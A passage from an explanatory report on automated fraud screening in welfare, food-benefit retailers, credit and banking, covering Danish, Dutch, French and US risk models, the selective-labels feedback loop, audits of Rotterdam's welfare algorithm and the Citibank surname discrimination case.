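ALERT is still in use. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Retailer Management Year End Summary Dashboard* (2026), updated in June 2026, lists it as a data source. Comparison with similar shops also still matters in court. In *Waby v. United States* (2025), a Rhode Island federal case, the evidence against a shop called GI Joes included an average number of benefit transactions 173% above that of comparable stores. Officials also concluded that the shop lacked the expensive stock and checkout equipment to make such sales, which is a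 better argument than the comparison alone.

Enforcement has grown. According to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Break the Rules, Pay the Price* (2026), the agency disqualified 2,136 shops in fiscal year 2025, equal to about 0.8% of the 265,427 that had permission to accept food stamps. According to The Gilmer Mirror's *USDA's Operation SNAP Back Hits the Five Boroughs* (2026), the department announced action against 170 shops in New York City in September 2026, after hundreds of undercover investigations. It also said that nearly 6,000 shops had been disqualified or suspended since the start of the Trump administration. An undercover purchase is much better evidence than a pattern of totals, so the New York cases do not raise the same doubts as Muna, at least where the investigators made the purchases themselves.

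The screening may also extend beyond shops. USDA (2026) describes an effort to find fraud using data on who qualifies for food stamps. In May 2025, the department directed the states to share this data.

The department's inspector general, USDA OIG (2025), counts about 2,000 convictions for retailer fraud from its investigations in fiscal years 2015 to 2024. How much fraud there is now is less clear. Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025) notes that the latest official estimate of retailer trafficking, 1.6%, dates from 2015 to 2017. Such estimates measure the share of benefits traded for cash, not the share of shops involved, which is needed to judge how many of ALERT's flags should be right.

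### "Really Single" and the unusual household

The Danish agency Udbetaling Danmark pays pensions, child benefits and other support to about 2.4 million people. Its Joint Data Unit combines public registers of homes, families, incomes and tax, and uses models to draw up what officials call a "wonderlist" of cases that deserve a closer look. Caseworkers at the agency or in the municipality then investigate. Tip-offs from neighbours and other authorities also lead to investigations.

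Single parents and single pensioners can receive extra money, so the agency uses a model called "Really Single" to check whether they are single. Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) identifies it as an isolation forest, an outlier detector that learns its baseline from recipients' records rather than following a written rule.

But officials still chose the model's inputs, and their choices reflect a view of how single people live. The inputs include the size of the home, the number of rooms, income, past partners and how long the person has stayed in the area. According to the agency's documentation, the income input helps find people who earn so little that they probably could not manage alone. The assumption is that someone else must be supporting them. Some of these people may have a hidden partner, but others are simply poor.

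Housing inputs appear to have the most influence. Amnesty International infers that the model is likely to pick out people who live alone in a large home, or with many others in a small one. An official gave the example of 20 adults registered in a two-room flat, which most people would find odd. A widow who lives with her son's family is a much less extreme case, but their flat may still be crowded by the standards of other recipients, even though she is single.

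Such households are far more common in some groups. Research from 2022 by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, cited by Amnesty International, found that 3% of elderly people in the Danish majority live in extended families. The figure is 14% for elderly Arabs, 22% for those from Turkey and 41% for those from Pakistan. If an input based on crowding raises the score for such homes, it would affect elderly people of Pakistani origin at over 13 times the rate of the elderly majority.

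Couples who live apart can also run into trouble. One man told Amnesty International that after his wife moved to a nursing home because of her disability, the municipality wrote to ask whether they were still married and suggested that they register as separated. They had been married for 46 years, and he had to sign a statement that they did not intend to divorce. His account shows how officials treated an unusual marriage, but not whether a model had selected the couple.

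Dane Age, the Danish organisation for older people, described the opposite problem. Some pensioners who live alone have had to explain how often they see a friend, whether they eat together and whether they do chores for each other. It is hard to prove that one is not part of a couple. Under the agency's guidelines, there are "no fixed boundaries" between being single and cohabiting, and two people may count as cohabiting without being in a relationship. Even a perfect detector would have trouble here, because two caseworkers could reach different conclusions about the same household.

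The agency reported that 54% of the cases it opened from this model in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. Precision was therefore about 46%, counting both mistakes and fraud as correct flags, which is respectable for a source of leads. Amnesty International concludes that the agency must ensure false positives do not occur, but no screening system could do that without missing most violations. It would be more useful to know who the 54% were. Precision could be much lower in one group than the overall 46%, as in the invented example with groups A and B, or there might be no gap.

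### "Model Abroad" and foreign ties

"Model Abroad" is used to find people who may have left Denmark without telling the agency and kept collecting benefits. Its risk score estimates how strong a person's ties are to each foreign country. The known inputs include citizenship, travel in and out of Denmark, property and bank accounts. Ties are rated "medium" or "high" relative to those of other recipients, so the baseline is again the typical person on benefits.

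The agency checked the scores against earlier investigations and decided to concentrate on people with medium or high ties to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Within that group, it selects those whose living conditions look most worth investigating. One reason for the focus is that Denmark has agreements with EEA countries that make checks easier there. Another is the belief, put forward by an official, that retired foreign citizens have a greater incentive to move because they have families to go home to.

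That may well be true on average, but using it against a particular pensioner is still stereotyping. Amnesty International goes further and sees no reasonable justification for using foreign ties at all. I think this is too strong, because a house and a bank account in another country are some evidence that a person has moved there, although many people who have them still live in Denmark. Citizenship is much weaker evidence, and it is the input most directly connected with origin. Amnesty suggests using tax residence instead, but someone who conceals a move may also leave their tax records unchanged.

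The agency replied that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad. A person comes up for investigation only if they have weak or no ties to Denmark and medium or high ties to another country. Citizenship on its own produces only a weak tie. If the model works as described, a naturalised pensioner with a Danish home and family should be fairly safe. A recent arrival with few relatives in Denmark has much less protection, even if they never leave the country.

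### What Amnesty could test, and the agency's reply

Amnesty International received documents on four models, with many of the inputs and all of the exact weights blacked out. The agency was reportedly using about 60 models in 2019. It refused access to code and data, saying that fraudsters could exploit the information. It also said that it held no demographic data and overwrote its old lists of high-risk cases. Amnesty therefore did not measure flag rates or false positive rates for any group. It inferred its findings about "Really Single" from the design and from interviews. These findings support a warning about who may be at risk, but they do not show that the model flags more migrants or disabled people. The case against "Model Abroad" is firmer because the agency confirms that the model uses citizenship.

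A separate legal article, *Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), finds gender discrimination in the agency's models for child-benefit recipients.

In a statement to the employment minister, the agency's board rejected much of Amnesty's report as factually wrong. Udbetaling Danmark (2024) says that the data unit uses no information on ethnicity or religion, that citizenship is not sensitive data, and that caseworkers examine every case before anyone loses money. It also denies Amnesty's charge that the system amounts to "social scoring", which EU law prohibits. Excluding ethnicity and religion does not resolve the concern about proxies such as household size and foreign property. Since the population register contains citizenship and place of birth, the agency could probably have compared flag rates by origin if it had kept its lists.

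The board also defended the scale of the checks. For pensions taken abroad, a computer first excludes 98% of pensioners. The agency opened 351 of these cases in 2023, and the checks led to 36 decisions that year, worth 9.2 million kroner in total, or around 250,000 kroner each. Sums that large may justify the effort, but if the decisions came mostly from that year's cases, about nine in ten investigations led to no decision. The published figures do not show how many of the people in those investigations had foreign backgrounds.

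### Denmark in 2025 and 2026

The controls have continued since Amnesty's report. *Effektmåling af kommunernes kontrolindsats 2025*, from KL, the association of Danish municipalities, counts 20,123 control cases that municipalities handled in 2025. A third of them, about 6,600, came from the Joint Data Unit. Nearly half came from the municipalities' own departments and a tenth from anonymous tips, so the models are an important source of cases but not the main one.

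Supervisors have challenged the secrecy around such systems more than the models themselves. In February 2025 the parliamentary ombudsman criticised how Udbetaling Danmark had handled a case linked to the data protection authority's survey of AI use, and urged it to reopen the case. Folketingets Ombudsmand's *Myndigheder kan ikke generelt undlade at ekstrahere forkerte oplysninger* (2025) sets out the principle that authorities cannot generally leave out facts because they are wrong or outdated if a decision was partly based on them. In 2026 the ombudsman began asking about AI in the municipalities, including whether a municipality that uses machine learning for control or profiling knows which criteria and patterns the system relies on.

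## How past investigations teach a model whom to suspect

When a municipality uses machine learning to decide whom to check, the software learns from old case files which traits to treat as suspicious, so staff do not have to specify them. The risk score can therefore reproduce the habits of earlier investigators, even if nobody now at the agency shares or knows about them.

### Why most people have no label

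Training starts with a table that has one row per person. The columns hold facts such as age, income and address, and the last one holds the label, "violation" or "no violation". The software adjusts the model until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The agency then uses the model to score people whose label it does not know.

A label is the result of an investigation, so a person whom nobody has investigated does not have one. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. An agency wants to know how common violations are among people with certain traits, but its files show only how common they were among the people with those traits whom it investigated. Bayes' rule links the two figures:

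recorded violation rate = base rate × (share of violators investigated ÷ share of all members investigated).

If investigators pick members of a group at random, they reach about the same share of its violators as of its other members. The ratio in brackets is then about 1, and the base rate in the files is roughly right. If investigators have good leads, they reach a larger share of the violators, and the recorded rate is too high. The order in which a model ranks people can change if one group's rate is multiplied by a larger factor than another's, but not if every group's rate is multiplied by the same factor.

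### Tip-offs in one group, random checks in the other

The two invented groups below are the same size and break the rules equally often. But in the first year, investigators check group A at random and group B by following tip-offs, three in ten of which prove correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Violators | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks in year 1 | 500, at random | 500, after tip-offs |
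| Violations found in year 1 | 50 | 150 |
| Violation rate in the files | 10% | 30% |
| Checks in year 2, by risk score | 0 | 1,000 |
| Violations found in year 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Violation rate in all files so far | 10% | 17% |

The tip-offs named 15% of group B's violators but only 5% of its members overall, so the recorded rate is three times the true one. The tip-offs are decent evidence against the people they name. But if the training table has no column for tip-offs, the model will link the high rate to whatever else distinguishes group B, such as a language or a postcode. It will then give high scores to members of group B whom nobody has reported.

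In the second year the agency sends its investigators to the people with the highest scores. Suppose the score reflects only group membership, and 10% of each group still breaks the rules. All 1,000 checks go to group B, where investigators without tip-offs find violations at the true rate of 10%. These results lower group B's recorded rate to 17%, which is still higher than group A's, so group B gets all the checks in the third year too. After ten years the two recorded rates would be about 11% and 10%. The investigators would have made 9,000 checks on innocent members of group B and none on group A, despite its 1,000 violators.

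The feedback loop can therefore do harm even if the error isn't growing, because the agency may go on checking the same people while new results slowly correct the model's estimate. The error does grow if the agency counts everyone without a recorded violation as honest, including people it never checked. Group A's apparent rate is then 0.5%, while group B's rises from 1.5% after the first year to 2.5% after the second, provided that investigators never catch the same person twice.

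Good leads concentrated in one group make that group look worse than it is. Checking a group more often does not distort its recorded rate, as long as the checks are random and investigators also record the clean results. Useless tip-offs do not distort it either, because the labels are accurate even when the tip-offs send investigators to innocent people.

Real agencies mix several ways of choosing cases. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, describes how the country's health insurance funds audit households for a means-tested supplementary insurance. The funds use a model trained on labelled cases to choose most of the households, and pick the rest at random or after tip-offs. They begin each audit by asking the banks for a year of statements from everyone in the household. About 8% of audits find an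 anomaly.

French police can also ask for a check on someone's family benefits. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that the police make several thousand of these requests a year, that they need not give reasons, and that the requests mainly concern young people from ethnic minorities and residents of poor neighbourhoods. The group is suing over the arrangement, so this is one side's account. If it is right about who is checked, an agency that used the results as training labels would have the problem in the table.

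Labels also depend on how hard investigators look. In a study commissioned by the French family benefits agency, Vincent Dubois found that inspectors tended to presume fraud when the model had selected a file, and to steer their inquiries accordingly. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes the study in *Mémoire en réplique*, a filing in a lawsuit against the agency. An inspector who searches a high-scoring household more thoroughly will probably find more small errors, which are then recorded as confirmation of the score.

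### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam is the best case to study because the city handed over its model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests to authorities in a dozen countries, but only Rotterdam provided the code, the list of inputs and the trained model (*Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination*, 2023).

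The city used a risk score from 2017 to 2021 to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture had helped build it. Officials ranked every recipient by score and referred the top tenth, from which they selected about 1,000 people a year on average. Some only had to send in bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

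Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes the model as a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns the same value to everyone who gives the same answers. Each of Rotterdam's trees has up to nine questions. The software builds one tree, compares its predictions with the labels, builds another tree to reduce the errors, and continues until there are 500. To score a person, it combines the values from all the trees and scales the result to a number between 0 and 1.

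The trees use 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, marital status, the length of a person's last relationship, whether they play sports and how often they have emailed the city. Some variables record caseworkers' opinions, including comments on physical appearance. With so many variables and trees, no official could have read the model and seen what it treated as suspicious.

### What was in the training files

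The training files covered people the city had already investigated. Some had come up in random samples, some through anonymous tips, and others through "theme investigations", in which officials checked a whole category of people, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The label did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes. A recipient who reads Dutch badly may well make more mistakes on forms, so the model could predict the label correctly and still be of little use in identifying who is cheating.

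About half the people in the files were labelled as violators, but when Rotterdam picked recipients at random, it found violations in only about 21%. By the formula above, violators were about 2.4 times as likely as recipients in general to end up in the files. This is strong evidence that the files were not a fair sample of recipients, but it does not show which groups were harmed. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical case in which tips uncover more violations than theme investigations do, and women are more often investigated because of tips. The model would then associate women with violations because of how officials had chosen whom to investigate. Nobody outside the city can tell whether that happened, because Rotterdam did not disclose how each person had come to be investigated.

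Rotterdam's files also included only 52 recipients under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880. Even if those 52 had been a random sample of young recipients, a violation rate of 50% among them would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, with nearly three times the influence of the next one. Changing only age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.56, and younger people scored higher.

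The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate at predicting violations than random selection. If that means checks found violations at 1.5 times the random sample's rate of 21%, then about 32 in every 100 people the model selected had broken a rule and 68 had not. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, called the model "essentially random guessing" after looking at a graph comparing the share of violators it caught with the share of innocent people it flagged. Her description seems a little too strong, since a 50% improvement would matter to an agency with few investigators. But the gain is small for a system that puts hundreds of people a year under suspicion, and it may not hold for recipients at large if the city measured it on the old case files.

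### Comparing groups and changing one trait

Rotterdam refused to release the training data but sent charts of each variable. The journalists found that the files behind the charts contained real records, without names or postcodes. They used these records to test the model in two ways, counting anyone with a score in the top tenth as flagged.

The group comparison tests for statistical parity. It compares, for example, the share of women in the files whom the model flags with the share of men, without adjusting for other differences between the groups. This measures the difference that people experience, but it cannot identify the cause, since the women may also be younger or poorer than the men.

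The swap test changes one variable and holds the others fixed. The journalists made two copies of the records, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Any difference in the scores must come from the model's use of that variable. Some variables cannot change alone. For example, a person with two children has to be a parent. The journalists therefore wrote more than 130 rules to keep the altered records consistent. They repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones, mostly with similar results.

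The two tests can give very different answers. In the group comparison, parents appeared among the people flagged almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the files would predict. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the figure for a parent of one child was 1.09, so most of the excess came from other characteristics parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. Women's average score, by contrast, was 0.01 higher than men's in the group comparison but almost 0.02 higher in the swap test, so other characteristics of the women in the files partly hid the effect of being a woman.

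| Who was compared | Test | Ratio of flag rates |
|---|---|---|
| People who had not passed the Dutch language requirement and people who had | Groups | Almost 2 |
| People with financial difficulties and people without | Groups | More than 2 |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch, on all measures together | Swap | 2.22 |
| Women and men | Swap | 1.25 |
| A mother in financial difficulty and a man with the opposite characteristics | Swap, several traits | Almost 3 |
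| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man | Swap, several traits | More than 5 |

The last two rows come from profiles the journalists assembled after interviewing more than a dozen people who had been investigated. When the journalists altered everyone's record to match the migrant mother, the model flagged over 26% of them. They estimated that the real threshold was lower than the one in their tests, and at that level the model would have flagged nearly half. But they built the profiles partly from traits they already knew raised the score, so the fivefold ratio compares a high-risk profile with its opposite and doesn't measure how migrant mothers in general compared with other recipients.

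About 20 variables concerned language. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people by language indirect discrimination based on origin, and language was the strongest proxy for ethnicity the journalists could find. People who spoke a language other than Dutch were over-represented by a factor of 1.4 among those flagged, but Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were under-represented. Many recipients had the language code 0, which raised their chance of being flagged, and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant.

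Language also affected scores indirectly. Caseworkers commented less often on the attitude of people with poor Dutch, perhaps because they could not talk much with them. In the migrant profile, the lack of a comment slightly raised the score.

### The missing labels and the city's reply

Lighthouse Reports acknowledges the most important limit of its analysis, which is that the journalists had the records but not the labels, so they could not calculate error rates for any group. They could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether the women it flagged were more or less likely to have broken a rule. An unequal flag rate alone does not prove bias. The swap test cannot show whether the model is biased either, because a trait may affect a model's output for good or bad reasons.

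Labels for the whole training set would have helped only partly, because they came from the same uneven investigations. The best evidence would have been the results of Rotterdam's random checks, broken down by group. The city had those results, but it gave the journalists neither the labels nor a list of the people it had picked at random.

Other limits are smaller. Some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child. The journalists also tested only the version of the model that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, but 70% of the variables were the same as in 2017 and 2018.

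Rotterdam largely accepted the findings. It said its own tests had found similar bias, and that it stopped using the model in 2021 because changing the variables four times had not removed the bias. It agreed that the Dutch-language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly. It added that no such model could ever be wholly free from bias. The code included a script for checking whether the model over-selected people by sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

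The city also defended the purpose of the checks. Recipients must report changes in their income or living situation, and overpayments are harder to repay when officials find them late. That is a good reason to check people, but it applies equally to random checks. It is also less reassuring to someone like Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. She told reporters that the investigations had damaged her health.

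### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

Rotterdam's model picked up origin mainly through language, but the Dutch tax authorities used nationality directly. In 2013 they introduced a system to find incorrect and possibly fraudulent childcare benefit claims, and it gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch.

Officials suspended the benefits of parents whom the system selected and pursued them for repayment, which left many in debt and some homeless. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* reports that tens of thousands of people were falsely accused of fraud, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. An official had to review each case the system flagged, but received no explanation of the score.

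Amnesty International also describes a feedback loop, in which the model adjusted itself to experience and went on flagging non-Dutch applicants more often. That is plausible, but using nationality directly would have raised their scores even without a loop, so it is hard to say how much the loop added. The model's role in the wider scandal is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports notes that officials also selected parents in other ways, and the harsh recovery rules would have ruined wrongly accused families however officials had chosen them.

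### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, uses a risk score on a much larger scale. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the agency processes data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores a month. In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the practice. Ten more organisations have since joined.

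The score is meant to find overpayments. Cnaf told its ethics committee in October 2025 that it had left out underpayments because recipients or local offices eventually correct 90% of those, compared with 40% of overpayments. A check can still uncover money that the agency owes the recipient.

A high score does not automatically lead to a check, and Cnaf argues that the score is therefore not a decision about anyone. But according to Cnaf's own figures, local offices checked 28% of recipients with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 within a year, and 63% of those with scores above 0.9. Nearly everyone at the very top of the list is checked, according to the ethics committee's minutes from November 2025.

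The Défenseur des droits, France's rights ombudsman, gave the court an opinion on 3 October 2025. It accepted that saving public money and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but concluded that Cnaf had not shown that checking some protected groups more heavily was a necessary and appropriate way to pursue them, or that there was no indirect discrimination. La Quadrature du Net says the opinion "confirmed" serious discrimination, which goes further than the opinion does. The ombudsman's narrower finding could still decide the case, because in French discrimination law the burden of proof shifts to the other side once a claimant presents facts suggesting discrimination. Cnaf disputes that this rule applies when no identified victim is suing.

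On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the source code of a new model, which it confirms it has used since that month (Cnaf, 2026). The coalition had still not received the version it originally sued over. The new code gives each input's weight as an odds ratio. An input with an odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of an overpayment when the other inputs stay the same, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 18%.

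In *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the coalition's lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, lists the inputs he objects to. The model has two parts, one for months when the agency filled in people's income automatically and one for months when it did not. The odds ratio for receiving more than 1,400 euros a month in benefits is 2.9 in the part with automatic income data and 1.9 in the other. For receiving more than 250 euros a month from a top-up for low-paid workers, it is about 2.6 or 2.7. An income of twice the minimum wage cuts the odds by half or more.

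His list includes neither sex nor nationality. But he cites an internal Cnaf study from October 2025, which found that single mothers and households with a member from outside the EU were over-represented among the top 5% of scores. An earlier version of the score, from 2014, rated single parents and disabled people on a particular allowance as higher risks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 822*.

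Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh quotes Cnaf as replying that the model will by its nature select more low-income households than wealthy ones, and that any other method would also affect some people more than others. Cnaf also says it needs the same facts to calculate benefits and considers the internal study unreliable. The first point has some merit, because benefits that change with income give people more to report and more chances to get it wrong, so poorer households may well have more overpayments. The argument about calculating benefits is weaker, because a fact can be necessary for that purpose without being a fair reason to investigate someone. The published odds ratios cannot show whether the pattern is real, since a model trained on skewed investigations would have odds ratios too.

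The Défenseur des droits left this model out of its general report of April 2026 because the case was pending. The report did distinguish changes in someone's situation, such as a new job, which can themselves cause an overpayment, from stable facts such as nationality or family status, which cannot. An agency therefore needs a much stronger justification for using stable facts. The new model uses both kinds of factor. It raises the scores of people who have gone on and off minimum income support, which is a change, and of people who simply have a child over 19.

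The coalition had expected a hearing in spring 2026. No ruling appears to have followed by early December.

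## Credit and payment fraud: thin records and suspicious surnames

Welfare agencies mostly check people who already receive money, but banks can turn people away before they get any. Banks do this with two kinds of screening, which check for different things.

A credit score predicts whether someone will repay. In the United States, it usually predicts whether the person will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. It is calculated from the person's credit report, which lists their loans and payments. Fraud screening checks whether an application or payment looks like one a genuine customer would make. It may look at whether an applicant's telephone number is valid, how many applications have come from the same postcode, or whether a card is suddenly being used for things its owner never buys. Someone with an excellent repayment record can still fail fraud screening.

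A short record counts against people in both credit scoring and fraud screening. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reports that the industry attributes about 15% of the variation in US scores to the length of a person's credit history and another 10% to the mix of loan types. A young adult who has never missed a payment can therefore score low because they have had only one card, for one year. Similarly, an outlier detector used in fraud screening tends to give higher anomaly scores to applicants who resemble few of the genuine customers in the data.

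### What a noisy score costs a good borrower

Thin files, meaning credit reports with few loans or few years of history, also make scores less accurate. This can harm good borrowers even if the scores are right on average. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, model a lender who combines a score with what is known about applicants in general. With the score as the only signal, the lender's best estimate of a person's creditworthiness is

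(*h* × *s* + *h*₀ × *μ*) / (*h* + *h*₀).

Here *s* is the applicant's creditworthiness as measured by the score, and *μ* is the average creditworthiness of similar applicants. The weight *h* is one divided by the variance of the score's errors, and *h*₀ is one divided by the variance of true creditworthiness among those applicants. A noisier score moves the estimate closer to the average.

Suppose that true creditworthiness has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the lender approves anyone whose estimated creditworthiness is above 1. Two applicants have scores that both indicate a creditworthiness of 2. If the errors in the first applicant's score have a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate is 1.6 and the lender approves the loan. If the errors in the second applicant's score have a standard deviation of 1.1, the estimate is 0.9 and the lender refuses. These numbers are invented,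 but the ratio between the two standard deviations, 2.2, is what Blattner and Nelson estimate for minority applicants compared with others. Noise also raises the estimates for poor risks towards the average, but this gets them a loan only if the lender's threshold is below the average.

### How much less accurate the scores are

Blattner and Nelson studied US mortgage applicants, using credit reports for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They linked the reports to property records and to marketing data with names and addresses, which they used to infer race and ethnicity.

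The researchers again faced the problem of selective labels, because an applicant who is refused a mortgage cannot default on it. More than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan product, so they instead checked whether each person fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying.

They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random person who later defaults as riskier than a random person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

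The cause could be the model or the data. A single model might fit the majority best, so the researchers trained a separate model for each group and also tried giving the smaller group more weight in training. Neither made much difference. When they sorted people by the number of accounts in their files, the AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two.

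Differences in the contents of files explained 46 to 53% of the accuracy gap, depending on the group. These contents include past defaults and whether someone has had a mortgage, which are also related to accuracy, so not all of this share can be attributed to thin files. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people whose incomes are less stable. Adding data on payday loans did not help.

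The researchers estimate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by up to half. This figure depends on their model of how lenders decide, so it is less certain than the accuracy gap. A refusal of credit keeps the applicant's file thin, which makes the next score less accurate too.

### Can a better model make up for thin files?

Blattner and Nelson conclude that better prediction technology cannot fix the problem, but Albanesi and Vamossy disagree. They trained a model combining a neural network with boosted decision trees on credit reports from a panel of one million US households, and compared it with a widely used credit score.

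| Group | AUC, existing score | AUC, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest fifth | 0.735 | 0.855 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 |
| Postcodes with a Black and Hispanic majority | 0.802 | 0.881 |
| Other postcodes | 0.864 | 0.910 |

The new model was more accurate for everyone, and the accuracy gap between richer and poorer borrowers fell by more than half. It was also less affected by thin files. If borrowers in the minority postcodes had the same mix of thin and thick files as everyone else, the existing score's AUC for them would rise by 0.019, but the new model's would rise by only 0.004.

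The two papers agree that existing scores are less accurate for these groups and that the contents of the files matter. They disagree less than they seem to, because Blattner and Nelson found that splitting or reweighting does little for models about as accurate as the commercial score, and a better model could still help. The papers also study different people, since one covers mortgage applicants and the other covers anyone with a credit report. The benefit for minority borrowers is less certain than it appears in the table, because in a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, the new model ranked minority borrowers slightly lower than the existing score did.

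*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) had much better information on race because it linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. In 2020 the average VantageScore 4.0 was 719 for White people and 621 for Black people. The gap came mainly from missed payments in early adulthood, most commonly unpaid bills for things like telephones, electricity and gas. Thin files were not the main reason, since about 91% of people had a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race.

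Bakker and colleagues also found that, among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. The score therefore understated the difference in risk, whereas one would expect a score that simply penalised Black borrowers to overstate it. However, among people with the same later repayment outcome, Black people had lower scores than White people.

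Noise could produce both results. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, a score with random errors but no systematic bias understated the true difference in default rates between groups. An inaccurate score can therefore hurt someone who will repay, even when it is too generous to their group as a whole.

### Citibank and surnames ending in "-ian"

In the clearest documented case of unfamiliar customers being treated as fraudsters, people made the judgement, not an algorithm. In November 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) announced that Citibank would pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian American applicants. Of this, $24.5 million was a penalty and $1.4 million was for the applicants.

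The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) concerns credit cards that Citibank issued for retailers between 2015 and 2021. Employees who reviewed applications by hand looked for surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan", especially when the applicant lived in or near Glendale, California. They suspected these applicants, whom some employees called "Armenian bad guys", of planning a "bust out", which means running up a large bill and then leaving the country or otherwise not paying.

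The reviewers refused many of these applicants outright. They asked others for proof of income, offered them worse terms, blocked their accounts or referred them to the fraud department. Managers enforced the practice, and employees who failed to spot and refuse such applications could receive lower performance ratings and pay. Supervisors also told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

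US law requires a lender to tell applicants why it refused them. In 2016, after declining someone with a "-yan" surname, a Citibank employee asked a colleague for "some reasons I can use" and settled on citing possible credit abuse. A false reason like this prevents the applicant from answering the real suspicion. It could also distort any model later trained on the bank's files, although the order does not say that Citibank trained one.

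The CFPB's statistical analysis found that reviewers refused people with these surnames more often than similar applicants, by a margin too large to be chance, and the bureau found no legitimate explanation. The order's findings do not give the size of the margin. Citibank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The order was due to last until 2028, but the bureau ended it on 16 October 2025. It said it did so because Citibank had fulfilled "certain obligations", including paying the penalty and compensation, and had taken steps to prevent future violations (CFPB, 2025). The bureau also waived any alleged failure to comply. ANCA-WR (2025), an Armenian-American campaign group, condemned the decision and said that reports of banks discriminating against Armenians had continued into 2025. In April 2026 members of Congress gave the bureau until 7 May to justify ending the order early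 and to list the obligations that Citibank had not met (*Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination*, 2026, published by Senator Adam Schiff's office).

### Automated screening of new accounts

The best public data on automated fraud screening come from Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) presents six artificial datasets, each with a million applications to open a bank account online. A generative model produced the datasets from a real bank's records, so they imitate the bank's customers without revealing their identities.

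The researchers trained 100 ordinary fraud models on the basic version and set each model's threshold to flag 5% of honest applicants. The models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as younger ones. Since the older group made up 23% of applicants, this implies false positive rates of roughly 11% for older applicants and 3% for younger ones.

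Banks have a reason to limit false positives, because customers they wrongly refuse may leave. However, an overall limit of 5% does not cap the rate for any one group.

The real records show a similar disparity. Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) tested models on more than 500,000 real applications to a bank in *FairGBM*. The ordinary model that caught the most fraud had a false positive rate about three times as high in one age group as in another. This only weakly confirms the earlier result, because both studies come from Feedzai and their data appear to have the same origin. But it does show that the generative model did not create the disparity.

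A model can catch fraud without a threefold gap in false positive rates. Cruz and colleagues also trained a model to keep these rates close together. It caught 66% of the fraud, and its lower false positive rate was 88% of its higher one. Ordinary models chosen by the same rule caught 61% of the fraud, and their lower rate was 67% of the higher one.

Part of the disparity may reflect a real difference in fraud, which was about twice as common among applications in the older group (1.8% compared with 0.9%). Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer older people more credit. If so, honest older applicants come under suspicion because criminals impersonate people their age. When the researchers made fraud equally common in both groups, many models treated the groups more equally. But when they made it five times as common in one group,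 the gap was no wider than in the basic version, so the difference in fraud rates probably doesn't explain the whole disparity.

### Payments and false declines

When a bank refuses a genuine customer's purchase, the industry calls it a false decline. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues describe *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) as the first published bias audit of models that screen payments. Several of them work for Featurespace, another fraud-detection company.

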